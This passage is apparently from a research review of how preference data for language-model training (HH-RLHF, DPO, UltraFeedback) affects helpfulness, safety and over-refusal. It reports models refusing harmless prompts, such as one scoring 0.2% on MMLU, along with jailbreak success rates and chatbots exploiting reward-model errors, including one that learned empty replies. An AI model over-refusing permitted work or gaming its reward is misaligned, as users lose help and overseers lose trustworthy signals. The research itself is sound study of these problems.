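| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

On helpfulness tasks, the first two rows here, the mixed models behave almost exactly like the helpful ones. The most obvious explanation is the data. The paper's training details give one dataset size, 161,000, which matches the full release, and describe the specialists as trained on its subsets. They don't mention matching the datasets by size or harmless share. If the team used the subsets whole, the mixed models saw 2.8 helpful comparisons for every harmless one, and the harmless specialists trained on about a quarter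 as much data as the mixed models. The effect that Tanwar and Atanasova call tension between objectives could then be partly due to helpful comparisons outnumbering harmless ones.

Imbalance doesn't explain all of the results. On three of the five tasks that call for refusal, the mixed models are closer to the harmless specialists, despite the shortage of harmlessness data. Models seem to need relatively few examples to learn refusal, as Bai and colleagues suspected.

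The two XSTest rows are also evidence against the view that mixing mainly does damage. Averaged over both rows, the mixed models score 75%, while the harmless specialists score 52% and the helpful specialists 51%, barely better than always picking the refusal or always picking the answer. On each row a specialist scores higher than the mixed models, but the mixed models are much better at deciding when to refuse, which is the task that matters.

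A cleaner version of this study would train each of the three kinds of model on 42,000 comparisons and test several shares of red-team data in the mixed ones. Bai and colleagues used this design, but without the newer tests.

### More safety data in preference training

Outside HH-RLHF, two studies from 2025 varied the amount of safety data in DPO training. *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined about 260,000 general examples with either 20,000 or 60,000 safety examples, for a safety share of about 7% or 19%. It tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

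For Llama, going from 20,000 to 60,000 examples raised the share of safe responses to hard real-world prompts from 71% to 78%, but lowered the average score on knowledge, reasoning and coding benchmarks from 67% to 60%. For Qwen, safe responses rose from 70% to 77% and the benchmark average fell from 79% to 71%. The first 20,000 examples had lowered benchmark scores almost not at all compared with the starting models, so the drop was not proportional to the number of examples.

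Tan and colleagues call the benchmark average "helpfulness", but it measures neither over-refusal nor whether users like the answers. Entering it in the same column as an XSTest refusal rate would combine two different outcomes.

Tan and colleagues also divided safety data by the kind of risk. Some prompts contain dangerous facts without obvious malice, such as a question that uses an obscure chemical name for heroin. Others show malicious intent without naming anything dangerous. Adding examples of malicious intent helped little after about 3,000, while performance on dangerous facts kept improving with more examples of that kind. Their explanation is that a model can't respond cautiously to the heroin question if it hasn't learned what the chemical name refers to. Their recommended recipe uses only 14,000 safety examples and beats both larger sets on the hard prompts (90% for Llama), but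 it also changes the loss function, so we can't attribute the improvement to the data alone.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, ran DPO on 4,000 pairs that teach a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), then repeated it with 12,000 pairs added from the helpful-base part of HH-RLHF. This lowered the harmless share from 100% to 25% without changing the number of safety pairs. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the WildJailbreak test, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

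| Model | Measure | Before | Safety pairs only | With helpful-base added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attacks that succeed | 40.1% | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 70.4% | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attacks that succeed | 18.3% | 6.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 54.5% | 11.8% | 55.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Attacks that succeed | 56.7% | 0.1% | 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 56.8% | 0.2% | 53.0% |

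Guessing would give 25% on MMLU, so a score of 0.2% means that Mistral had more or less stopped answering. Mou and colleagues inspected outputs and found that models trained only on safety data often refused harmless instructions. Adding the helpful pairs restored the exam scores but removed much of the protection, and Llama ended up slightly easier to attack than before training. The same 4,000 safety pairs had very different effects depending on what accompanied them, so their number isn't enough to predict safety. Adding the helpful pairs also increased the total from 4,000 to 16,000, which makes the effects of dilution and longer training hard to separate.

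### The kind of safety data in supervised fine-tuning

Three studies from 2026 give the most detailed evidence about kinds of safety data, but none of them used preference pairs for these results. They mainly used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a given response to each prompt, without a rejected response to compare it with. It is uncertain how well their findings carry over to preference data, though they should apply at least to the imitation stage that often comes before DPO.

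In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the data mixture as in the 2022 experiment, but used a different kind of data to counterbalance the harmful prompts. They mixed harmful prompts paired with safe responses and over-refusal examples, which are harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with useful answers. They fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B model that had no earlier safety training on 2,400 examples in three compositions, and averaged the results over several public benchmarks.

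| Composition of the 2,400 examples | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal | Separation $d$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety only | 2.1% | 56.5% | 1.9 |
| Half and half | 4.4% | 27.7% | 2.3 |
| Over-refusal examples only | 27.4% | 18.1% | 1.5 |

The even mix scored about two points lower on safety than safety data alone, but it halved over-refusal. Its $d$, calculated here from the averages, is the highest of the three, so the mix made the model better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The identity-term filter had not improved this ability.

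Li and colleagues also varied the number of safety and over-refusal examples separately and measured the results on validation prompts. Increasing the safety examples from 600 to 1,800 cut unsafe responses from 2.75% to 0.70%, while over-refusal stayed between 11% and 13%. Adding 1,200 over-refusal examples to 1,200 safety examples cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4%, while unsafe responses rose from 0.85% to 1.10%, a difference of five prompts in 2,000. The validation prompts came from the same sources as the training data, which probably explains why over-refusal is so much lower here than on the public benchmarks.

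Dataset size mattered much less. When the team trained the same model only on safety examples, over-refusal was 52% with a random 2,400 of them and 49% with all 19,000.

The wording of the safe response also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each response in 256 safety examples into a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that") and the rationale that follows it. They mixed the safety examples with 1,024 general ones, so safety data made up 20% of the training set in every condition. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the safe XSTest prompts after training on refusal plus rationale, but 71% after training on the rationale alone. For Mistral-7B, the share rose from 49% to 75%. Llama's compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

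Moving the stock refusal from the start of the response to the end raised Llama's figure from 39% to 60%. Rationales that named the specific danger in the request gave the highest figure, 80%, with compliance of 4% and 5% on the two harmful benchmarks. Kim and Kim argue that a stock opening teaches a model to react to surface features of a prompt, such as the word "kill". Over-refusal differed by dozens of points between conditions with the same harmless share and the same prompts, so coding studies by harmless share alone can miss large differences.

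Xue, Qi and colleagues (*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, 2026) traced over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful prompts. If a model learns to refuse a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents, it may also link refusal with filing cabinets and with asking for help. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep everything else, then trained on the rewritten prompts paired with helpful answers.

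Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these matched prompts with about 22,000 generic ones. A Llama-3 model refused 96% of school maths problems with the generic set and 1% with the matched set. On a hard over-refusal benchmark, the refusal rate fell from almost 100% with the generic set to 59% with the matched set. However, attacks succeeded more often with the matched set, for example 8.0% of the time instead of 1.4% on one benchmark. The study detected refusals by keyword, and the model still over-refused more than it had before safety training. But a difference this large, in favour of a set about ninety times smaller, is hard to attribute to the amount of benign data.

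### Is the tradeoff inherent?

Bai and colleagues describe helpfulness and harmlessness as partially anti-correlated objectives and report that the conflict was less severe in larger models. Chehbouni and colleagues reject the idea that a safer model must be less useful, and blame the tradeoff on oversimplified objectives and poor data. Tanwar and Atanasova point to interference inside the network, where the two objectives compete for the same neurons.

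Part of the disagreement is about what the tradeoff is. If someone asks for instructions to kill a neighbour, the most helpful answer to that person is also the most harmful one, and no dataset will change this. Chehbouni and colleagues accept this point. The dispute is only about cases like refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, where answering harms nobody. The definitions of helpfulness and harmlessness allow a model to score perfectly on both halves of XSTest.

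The below-chance scores from 2022 show only that a rule learned from one kind of prompt fails on the other. They are often the first evidence cited for an inherent conflict, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because one model can learn both rules, as the mixed reward models did. Bai and colleagues suggested that a reward model may first classify the prompt and then apply the matching standard. If so, the conflict comes from misclassified prompts, and a model that classifies them better should show less of it.

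It also explains why larger models do better with mixed data. In Tanwar and Atanasova's SmolLM2 models, the mixed version's validation accuracy was below the two specialists' average by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. That fits the 2022 result, but their GPT-2 models show no such trend (the gaps were 4.8, 3.5 and 5.9 points from smallest to largest). Over-refusal also persists at 7 or 8 billion parameters, where Li and colleagues and Kim and Kim still measured rates above 50% with unfavourable data. The strongest evidence on size concerns the accuracy of reward models, and it is less certain that over-refusal in finished chatbots shrinks in the same way.

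The neuron experiments offer some support for real interference. Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons most active for each objective and found that about half were the same, compared with 30% for random selections. Switching off the shared neurons lowered the mixed models' accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the others lowered accuracy by little more than a point at most. When they copied activity in the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model, the two copies tended to change harmlessness results in opposite directions, but there was almost no such pattern on helpfulness tasks. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and the data were probably unbalanced, so the experiments show how a conflict can look inside a small network but don't establish whether better data would remove it.

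Mixing two kinds of training data doesn't always hurt performance. When Bai and colleagues combined their data with comparisons of text summaries, large reward models did as well on both as models trained on only one. So the problem with mixing helpfulness and red-team comparisons is specific to that combination, and could come from either the two goals or the way Anthropic collected the data. We can't tell which from Bai and colleagues' experiments, because they all used the same red-team data.

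The later studies partly show whether the tradeoff is fixed or depends on the data. If it were fixed, changing the data would only move a model along it, so each gain in safety would increase over-refusal. Some changes look like that, including the identity-term filter and the addition of helpful-base pairs by Mou and colleagues. Others improved one side while barely worsening the other. Li and colleagues did this using safe prompts that sound dangerous, and Kim and Kim did it by deleting a stock phrase, which raised Llama's $d$ from roughly 1.8 to 2.3. Most of the over-refusal in these experiments therefore came from the data and was avoidable.

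Safety training can also reduce general ability, but this loss seems avoidable. Mou and colleagues repeated their training with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. After supervised fine-tuning on safety data alone, successful attacks on Qwen fell from 40% to 8%, and its exam and maths scores dropped by less than two percent. When all the weights were trained on the same data, its maths score fell by 15%. Safety examples therefore don't have to erase other skills, although Mistral still lost about 6% on MMLU with LoRA.

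Some tradeoff will probably remain for ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues discuss a prompt about how to track a son's social media accounts. A worried parent or a stalker could send it, and a model that sees only the text has to treat them alike. The model can reduce the risk by explaining the legitimate methods and declining to help with hacking, but it can't eliminate the risk for both users at once.

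## Separating online and model-generated data from base data

Two training sets can have the same prompts and share of harmlessness data but contain responses from different models. Teams often replace a dataset's original responses with new ones from GPT-4o, several open models or the model they are training.

### Why the source of the responses matters

A reward model can give inaccurate scores to responses that are unlike its training data. Bai and colleagues compare two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work. One says only that the assistant doesn't know, while the other is a fluent explanation with errors, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538). Their reward models scored the second much higher. This may be because humans wrote both responses, while the reward models were trained only on text written by language models.

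Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it pushes a chatbot towards very high-scoring responses, which are rare in the original data. To measure the effect, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot against the first reward model and graded it with the second. The two reward models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the chatbot was exploiting errors in the first reward model.

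More comparisons of the old kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that if a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, training can miss the best chatbot even with unlimited data. But a chatbot can still improve with comparisons of another model's responses. Almost all of Anthropic's comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models, yet they improved chatbots more than fifty times smaller.

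DPO has no separate reward model, but the source of the responses matters there too. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which model minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

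The formula rewards any feature that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose the chosen responses come from GPT-4o and 60% of them contain a numbered list, while the rejected ones come from the model in training and 50% of them do. If the two sets are otherwise alike, the ratio is 1.2 for responses with lists and 0.8 for the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the odds of writing a list grow by a factor of $(1.2/0.8)^{10} \approx 58$, so the optimal model uses lists 98% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, but a small difference in style between two sources can still become a large part of what a model learns.

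### Anthropic's online experiment

Bai and colleagues designed the online round to solve this problem and retrained on the old and new comparisons together. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on the static data. But the online models also had more training data, better reinforcement learning settings, and a reward model that accepted twice as much text.

A controlled experiment removed these differences. The team trained one 52-billion-parameter chatbot on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the base round, and another on the same total number split evenly among base, rejection-sampled and online comparisons, with about 15,000 of each. Both runs used the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the mixture.

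The result is good evidence that newer responses make better training data for helpfulness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the online comparisons. Rejection-sampled data made up another third of the mixture and may have produced some or all of the gain. The reinforcement learning prompts also differed, because each run took them from its own comparisons. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would make the later labels better too.

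They also tested their final reward model, trained on all three rounds, on held-out comparisons from each. It agreed with the crowdworker's choice 74% of the time on base data, 70% on rejection-sampled data and 67% on online data. Bai and colleagues infer that better responses are harder to tell apart. In a separate test, accuracy also fell as they restricted the comparisons to pairs in which both responses scored highly. The online round was the smallest, so the reward model had fewer examples of online data to learn from.

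A seven-point difference between test sets is large enough to reverse a ranking, so a reward model with 69% accuracy on helpful-online may well be better than one with 72% on helpful-base.

### Online data and the harmless share

The online round lowers the harmless share because it has no red-team comparisons. The table uses the rounded counts from the original paper. The last row is a hypothetical control in which 22,000 online comparisons replace the same number of older helpful ones.

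| Training data | Helpful | Red-team | Total | Harmless share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base and rejection-sampled | 96,000 | 44,000 | 140,000 | 31% |
| The same plus online | 118,000 | 44,000 | 162,000 | 27% |
| Online swapped in | 96,000 | 44,000 | 140,000 | 31% |

Adding online data to this set therefore changes the source of the responses, lowers the harmless share by four points, and enlarges the dataset by 16%. The lower share probably matters little for a large reward model, because the 2022 results varied little across mixtures in this range. But moving from the two base subsets to the full public release cuts the harmless share from 49% to 26%. If a team's model refuses less after that move, the extra helpfulness data could fully explain the change, as the helpful-base pairs in the experiment by Mou and colleagues suggest.

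The controlled experiment can't show how online data affects harmlessness, because both of its chatbots were trained only for helpfulness. Even the swap in the last row would test only the effect of online *helpfulness* data on harmlessness. To test online harmlessness data, people would have to red-team the later chatbots and label the results, and HH-RLHF has no such comparisons.

### Three meanings of "online"

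Bai and colleagues say they use "online" unconventionally, because they train a new model each round instead of continuing to train the same one. The word has at least two other common meanings.

| Meaning | Source of the responses | Source of the labels | New responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds of human labelling | Chatbots from earlier rounds | Crowdworkers | About once a week |
| Sampling during training | The model in its current state | Usually a language model or reward model | Throughout training |
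| Iterated DPO | The model at the start of each round | Usually a reward model | Once per round |

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, one example of sampling during training. At each step, the current model writes two responses, another language model picks the better one, and the current model learns from that pair. In iterated DPO, a team instead generates and labels a whole dataset, trains on it, and repeats the process with the new model. The two methods differ in degree, since a team can choose how many updates to make before generating new responses.

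Pan and colleagues use "online DPO" for a setup in which only the rejected responses are new and the chosen ones stay fixed. They show mathematically that, for small $\beta$, this setup is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The two also performed similarly, with win rates of 37.6% and 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with reference answers.

The helpful-online subset causes further confusion. Its responses were new to Anthropic's chatbots in 2022, but for any other model they are a fixed dataset generated by different models. *Leftover Lunch* (2023), for example, reports experiments that used all four HH-RLHF subsets to train a LLaMA-7B model with *offline* methods, which generate no responses during training. Describing that model as "trained on online data" would be accurate but very misleading.

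### Self-generated pairs and safety

The most detailed evidence on response source and safety comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*. They tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first gave each model supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then ran DPO on the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, changing only the response pairs between runs.

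To measure safety, they gave each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as a successful attack. They also report a keyword measure, which looks for standard refusal phrases. The averages over the six models in this table were calculated for this report.

| Responses in each pair | How one became "chosen" | Attacks that succeed, GPT-4o rating | Attacks that succeed, keywords |
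| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both from the model itself | Reward model | 14% | 54% |
| Pool of 11 models | Reward model | 22% | 36% |
| Both from the original dataset | Human label | 26% | 74% |
| Pool of 6 similar-sized models | Reward model | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o and the model itself | Always GPT-4o | 54% | 77% |
| Larger open models and the model itself | Always the larger model | 55% | 85% |
| Human-chosen response and the model itself | Always the human-chosen one | 57% | 86% |

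By GPT-4o's ratings, self-generated pairs gave the safest version of all six models. The pattern was similar when the team used prompts from harmless-base.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last three rows to superficial cues. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. The model could therefore lower the loss by learning GPT-4o's style, as in the numbered-list example. Self-generated responses share a style, so the model has to learn from their content. The team looked for the cue in one of the mixed datasets by matching response lengths, removing formatting, and matching relevance to the prompt. Attack success was 51% before these changes and 49%, 60% and 53% after them, so none of these cues was the main cause.

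Another explanation is that many of the labels were wrong. In the last three rows, no one checked that the "rejected" response was worse. These models had already had safety training, so some of their own responses were probably good refusals, which DPO then trained them to avoid. The third and last rows fit this explanation. Both use the same chosen responses, but attack success rises from 26% to 57% when the model's own response replaces the original rejected one. Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which a reward model ranks GPT-4o's response against the model's own. Results for that variant would help to separate the two explanations, but their safety table doesn't include any.

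Comparing the first two rows is a fairer test of source alone, because a reward model made the choices in both. The advantage of self-generated pairs shrinks to 8 percentage points on average. With 100 requests per model, it is clearly larger than sampling error only for the two Llama models. On the keyword measure, the advantage reverses, apparently because many answers from the self-trained models contained no stock refusal but weren't harmful enough for a score of 5. The study didn't measure over-refusal, so we can't tell whether the self-trained models are better at recognising harmful requests or just more cautious.

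The abstract also reports that responses from several models improve performance on general tasks. The averages over five benchmarks hardly support this, since they differ by at most two percentage points between data sources for any one model. The exception is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. All six models scored higher on it, by 4 to 11 points, when trained on pairs with GPT-4o responses than on self-generated pairs. This is plausibly because a small model can already write a refusal but can't learn new facts from its own responses. The general results come from separate training runs on UltraFeedback prompts, so they don't show a tradeoff within one model.

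Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, tried two kinds of chosen response for safety prompts while training a 1.9-billion-parameter model. Human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. Refusals that the model wrote itself, with help from a system prompt, caused neither problem, though the report gives no figures for this comparison. But self-generated pairs don't always work. The technical report *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model safer with DPO, using pairs from an existing corpus, from the model itself and from a third party. All three failed, although training metrics can look excellent in such cases.

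Developers still use both approaches. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes safety pairs sampled from the model being trained, while *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes pairs from five open models. The Nemotron pairs are used to train a reward model, so the DPO results may not apply to them.

### Response quality and the starting model

Responses from different sources usually differ in quality, and Pan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of source from that of quality. They had a reward model sort responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five quality levels, then ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the rejected response was always the worst, raising the chosen response from low to best increased the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% when they always chose the best response and changed the rejected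 one.

They also replaced some of the rejected responses with new ones from the model itself. When the new responses made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose by 4.9 points if the chosen responses were good, but by only 1.9 points if they were poor. So the benefit of self-generated data depends on the quality of the chosen responses paired with it.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference data built on the principle that the gap between the two responses matters more than the quality of the chosen response or the rejected one. Pan and colleagues found that widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only about one point on their benchmarks, none of which measured safety. In *More is Less*, however, changing only the rejected responses more than doubled attack success.

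The effect of response source can reverse depending on the starting model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice…?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared existing UltraFeedback responses with on-policy responses, which come from the model in training. The same reward model labelled both sets, so the labelling rule didn't change with the source. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates after one round of DPO.

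| Starting model | Before DPO | Existing responses | On-policy responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (supervised fine-tuning only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

On-policy data was better for Llama and worse for the other two. When its first round had used existing responses, Zephyr did much better in a second round with on-policy data (33.3%) than with more existing responses (23.8%). Sun and colleagues suggest that a weakly trained model first needs varied responses from elsewhere, and benefits from its own only once they are good enough. Averaging the effect of on-policy data over studies with different starting models could therefore hide real effects in opposite directions. This experiment, too, covers only helpfulness.

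The best source may also depend on the training method. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), each method could use whichever of six data settings suited it best. This is fair to the methods, but the winner and the baseline may have trained on different responses.

Sampling from the current model doesn't protect against a poor labeller. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran online DPO on HH-RLHF prompts. All responses came from the current model, so their experiments vary how pairs are selected but not where responses come from. Choosing the most informative pairs took about 20 times as long as choosing at random and gave no consistent advantage in win rate. They suspect that the current model's responses are already so relevant that random selection works well enough.

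The choice of labeller had much more serious consequences. In one harmlessness run, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned from labels from a safety reward model. Its average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, and it gave empty replies to all 16 prompts the team checked. The same reward model scored these replies above the original model's more than 70% of the time.

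## Checking preference labels, filters and test splits

Two teams can start from the same prompts and responses, use the same dataset name, and still train on different data because one of them relabelled or dropped some pairs. They can also train identical models and report different results under that name because they tested on different prompts.

### From ratings to a single preference

According to Afzali and colleagues, the widely used binarized version of UltraFeedback labels the highest-scoring of the four responses to a prompt as chosen and a random pick from the other three as rejected. This gives about 61,100 training pairs. If the four responses score 8, 7.5, 5 and 2, the rejected one may be nearly as good as the chosen one or far worse, and the label doesn't show which. Repeating the random draw would produce the same pair for only about a third of the prompts.

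Teams can also rank the responses differently. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ranking by GPT-4's overall score with ranking by the average of its ratings for separate qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They ran DPO on the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with 60,908 pairs each time. Using the average raised the instruction-following score from 51.1 to 52.8. The safety score barely changed, from 92.1 to 91.9, though each figure seems to come from a single run.

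Some labeling rules change what a label depends on as well as how responses rank. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) splits scores at their median, so a response's label depends on the rest of the dataset rather than on the other response to the same prompt. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) includes a "safe-first" baseline for PKU-SafeRLHF that labels pairs by helpfulness if both responses are safe and by harmlessness otherwise.

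When helpfulness and safety conflict, a single label has to favour one of them. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 ICML paper, looked for signs of this in binarized UltraFeedback by re-scoring 500 random pairs and counting how often each scorer ranked the chosen response higher. Two general-purpose reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B and ArmoRM-8B, agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. ArmoRM's safety component, trained on a separate safety dataset, BeaverTails, agreed only 45.2% of the time.

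Agreement of about 73% is typical. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, found that another reward model agreed with 70–80% of the labels in UltraFeedback and three other preference datasets. ArmoRM's slightly higher figure may partly reflect training on UltraFeedback, since the ICML study describes only Skywork as trained without it.

The safety scorer's 45.2% is just below chance (p = 0.033), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 50%. The difference between this figure and 74.6% is much clearer, and it probably reflects what each scorer rates, because both are parts of the same model. The labels evidently don't track this measure of safety.

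But the result doesn't establish that the labels favour harmful responses. Many UltraFeedback prompts ask for ordinary information, and a safety scorer will still give different scores to two answers about photosynthesis, perhaps because of their length or tone. If one pair in ten involved safety and the scorer agreed with half of the labels on the rest, overall agreement of 45.2% would mean that it agreed with only 2% of the labels on the safety pairs. That is hard to believe, so some of the disagreement probably comes from harmless prompts.

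With only one scorer, we also can't tell whether the labels or the scorer's own standards are unusual. *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant) argues that safety annotation lacks a clear ground truth and depends on the annotators' backgrounds. A second safety scorer, trained on different data and applied only to pairs with at least one risky response, would be far more informative.

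Re-scoring can't show how the labels affect a trained model either. In 2024 experiments by Ivison and colleagues, Tülu 2's safety score was 91.8 before training on UltraFeedback and about 92 afterwards. The choice of prompts had a larger effect. Training only on UltraFeedback's prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, lowered the score to 87.5.

The clues to the rule are the word "binarized", phrases such as "overall score", "fine-grained" or "median", and the number of pairs. About 61,100 pairs, before any length filter, suggests the version with the random rejected response, while 60,908 suggests the version that Ivison and colleagues used. If a paper mentions only UltraFeedback and its 64,000 prompts, the rule is unknown.

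### Cleaned and relabelled pairs

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, cleaned HH-RLHF to make CHH-RLHF. They showed GPT-4 both responses in each pair and asked four times which was better. They told it to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, and to make no choice if both responses were toxic or harmful. They kept a pair if GPT-4 picked the same response at least three times. They removed toxic pairs, pairs on which GPT-4 split two to two, and pairs with identical or empty responses.

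| Data | Pairs | Removed as toxic | Removed for other reasons | Kept, GPT-4 agrees with label | Kept, GPT-4 disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless-base, test | 2,307 | 903 (39%) | 120 (5%) | 799 (35%) | 485 (21%) |
| Helpful-base, test | 2,341 | 18 (1%) | 78 (3%) | 1,706 (73%) | 539 (23%) |
| Helpful-rejection-sampled, test | 2,746 | 19 (1%) | 136 (5%) | 1,764 (64%) | 827 (30%) |
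| Helpful-online, test | 1,134 | 6 (1%) | 65 (6%) | 584 (51%) | 479 (42%) |
| Training set | 76,256 | 634 (1%) | 2,970 (4%) | 51,714 (68%) | 20,938 (27%) |

Cleaning removed 44% of harmless-base but only 4–6% of each helpful subset. This lowered the harmless share of the four test subsets combined from 27% to 18%. The large number of toxic pairs is consistent with the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, which also found quality problems in HH-RLHF.

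The "HH-RLHF" training set in this paper has 76,256 comparisons, while the full release has 160,800. The smaller figure is exactly 20,000 less than the combined size of helpful-base and helpful-rejection-sampled, and only 1% of these pairs were toxic, so the paper's training set appears to contain no red-team comparisons.

GPT-4 would reverse between 21% and 42% of the labels, depending on the subset, but the original labels aren't necessarily wrong. Red-teamers judged only which response was more harmful, while GPT-4 also had to consider helpfulness. If the chosen response curtly refuses to help with a prank and the rejected one suggests something mild, both labels are defensible. The prompt template also always lists the original chosen response first, so if GPT-4 tends to favour one position, that would distort the counts. The reversal rate is highest for helpful-online, where Bai and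 colleagues' reward model was also least accurate.

Liu and colleagues then used DPO to train two older models, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-7B, on the original data and, separately, on the cleaned data. They scored the models' responses with a separate reward model, Starling-34B. For both trained models, cleaning raised the average score by 0.8 on harmlessness prompts and by 0.3 or 0.4 on helpfulness prompts. If Starling's scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.8 means that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response about 69% of the time, and a difference of 0.3 means about 57%.

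These gains are respectable, but they don't show that removing bad pairs helped. Disagreements outnumbered removals almost six to one in the training set, so most of the benefit may come from replacing crowdworkers' labels with GPT-4's. Starling was also trained on AI feedback, so it might favour models trained on similar labels. The experiment didn't measure over-refusal.

A later study, *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), examined what a reward model learns from the original labels. It compared two public reward models with 435 million parameters each. Both were trained on the same three datasets for tasks such as summarising text, and one was also trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 checked each text in the 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. A regression then estimated how much each feature added to a response's score, holding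 the prompt and the other features constant.

Training on HH-RLHF broadly taught the reward model what the dataset's makers intended. Before training, it scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, and afterwards it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. Its bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model still ranked the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs it had trained on. In 8% of pairs, it had agreed with the human label before this training but disagreed afterwards. GPT-4's judgement matched the human label in 86% of pairs where both reward models agreed with the label, but in only 34% of pairs where both disagreed with it. This suggests that many of the labels in the second group are mistaken or at least debatable, although GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias, such as a bias towards polished prose.

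Revel and colleagues report that GPT-4 was indifferent on 73% of pairs. In the training set of Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 split evenly on only 3%. The two studies used different pairs, but their methods probably explain most of the gap. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between two responses, while Revel and colleagues had it label each text for helpfulness and harmlessness and counted matching labels as indifference. The estimated share of wrong labels therefore depends heavily on what the scorer is asked.

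When a filter is part of a new method, readers can easily credit its effect to the loss function. Fang and colleagues reported a pooled reward score of 57.7 for their method, CLHA. The best competing method, PRO, scored 55.4. PRO comes from *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) and trains a model to rank responses. Without its filter, which screens the data with a reward model, CLHA scored 55.5, only 0.1 more than PRO. Keeping the filter but removing the new loss lowered the score just as much, so the gain seems to depend on both.

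Filtering can improve a model's general ability, but studies may not measure its effect on safety. Djuhera and colleagues used both prompt quality and reward scores to select pairs from five datasets. Their mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks, but none of their 14 benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

A paper may describe its preference data as "denoised", "rescored" or "relabelled", or mention a reward model when describing the training data. Either suggests that the data was cleaned. Another clue is a number of comparisons that matches no combination of the released subsets. Readers can then check whether the baseline was also trained on the cleaned data.

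### The choice of test prompts

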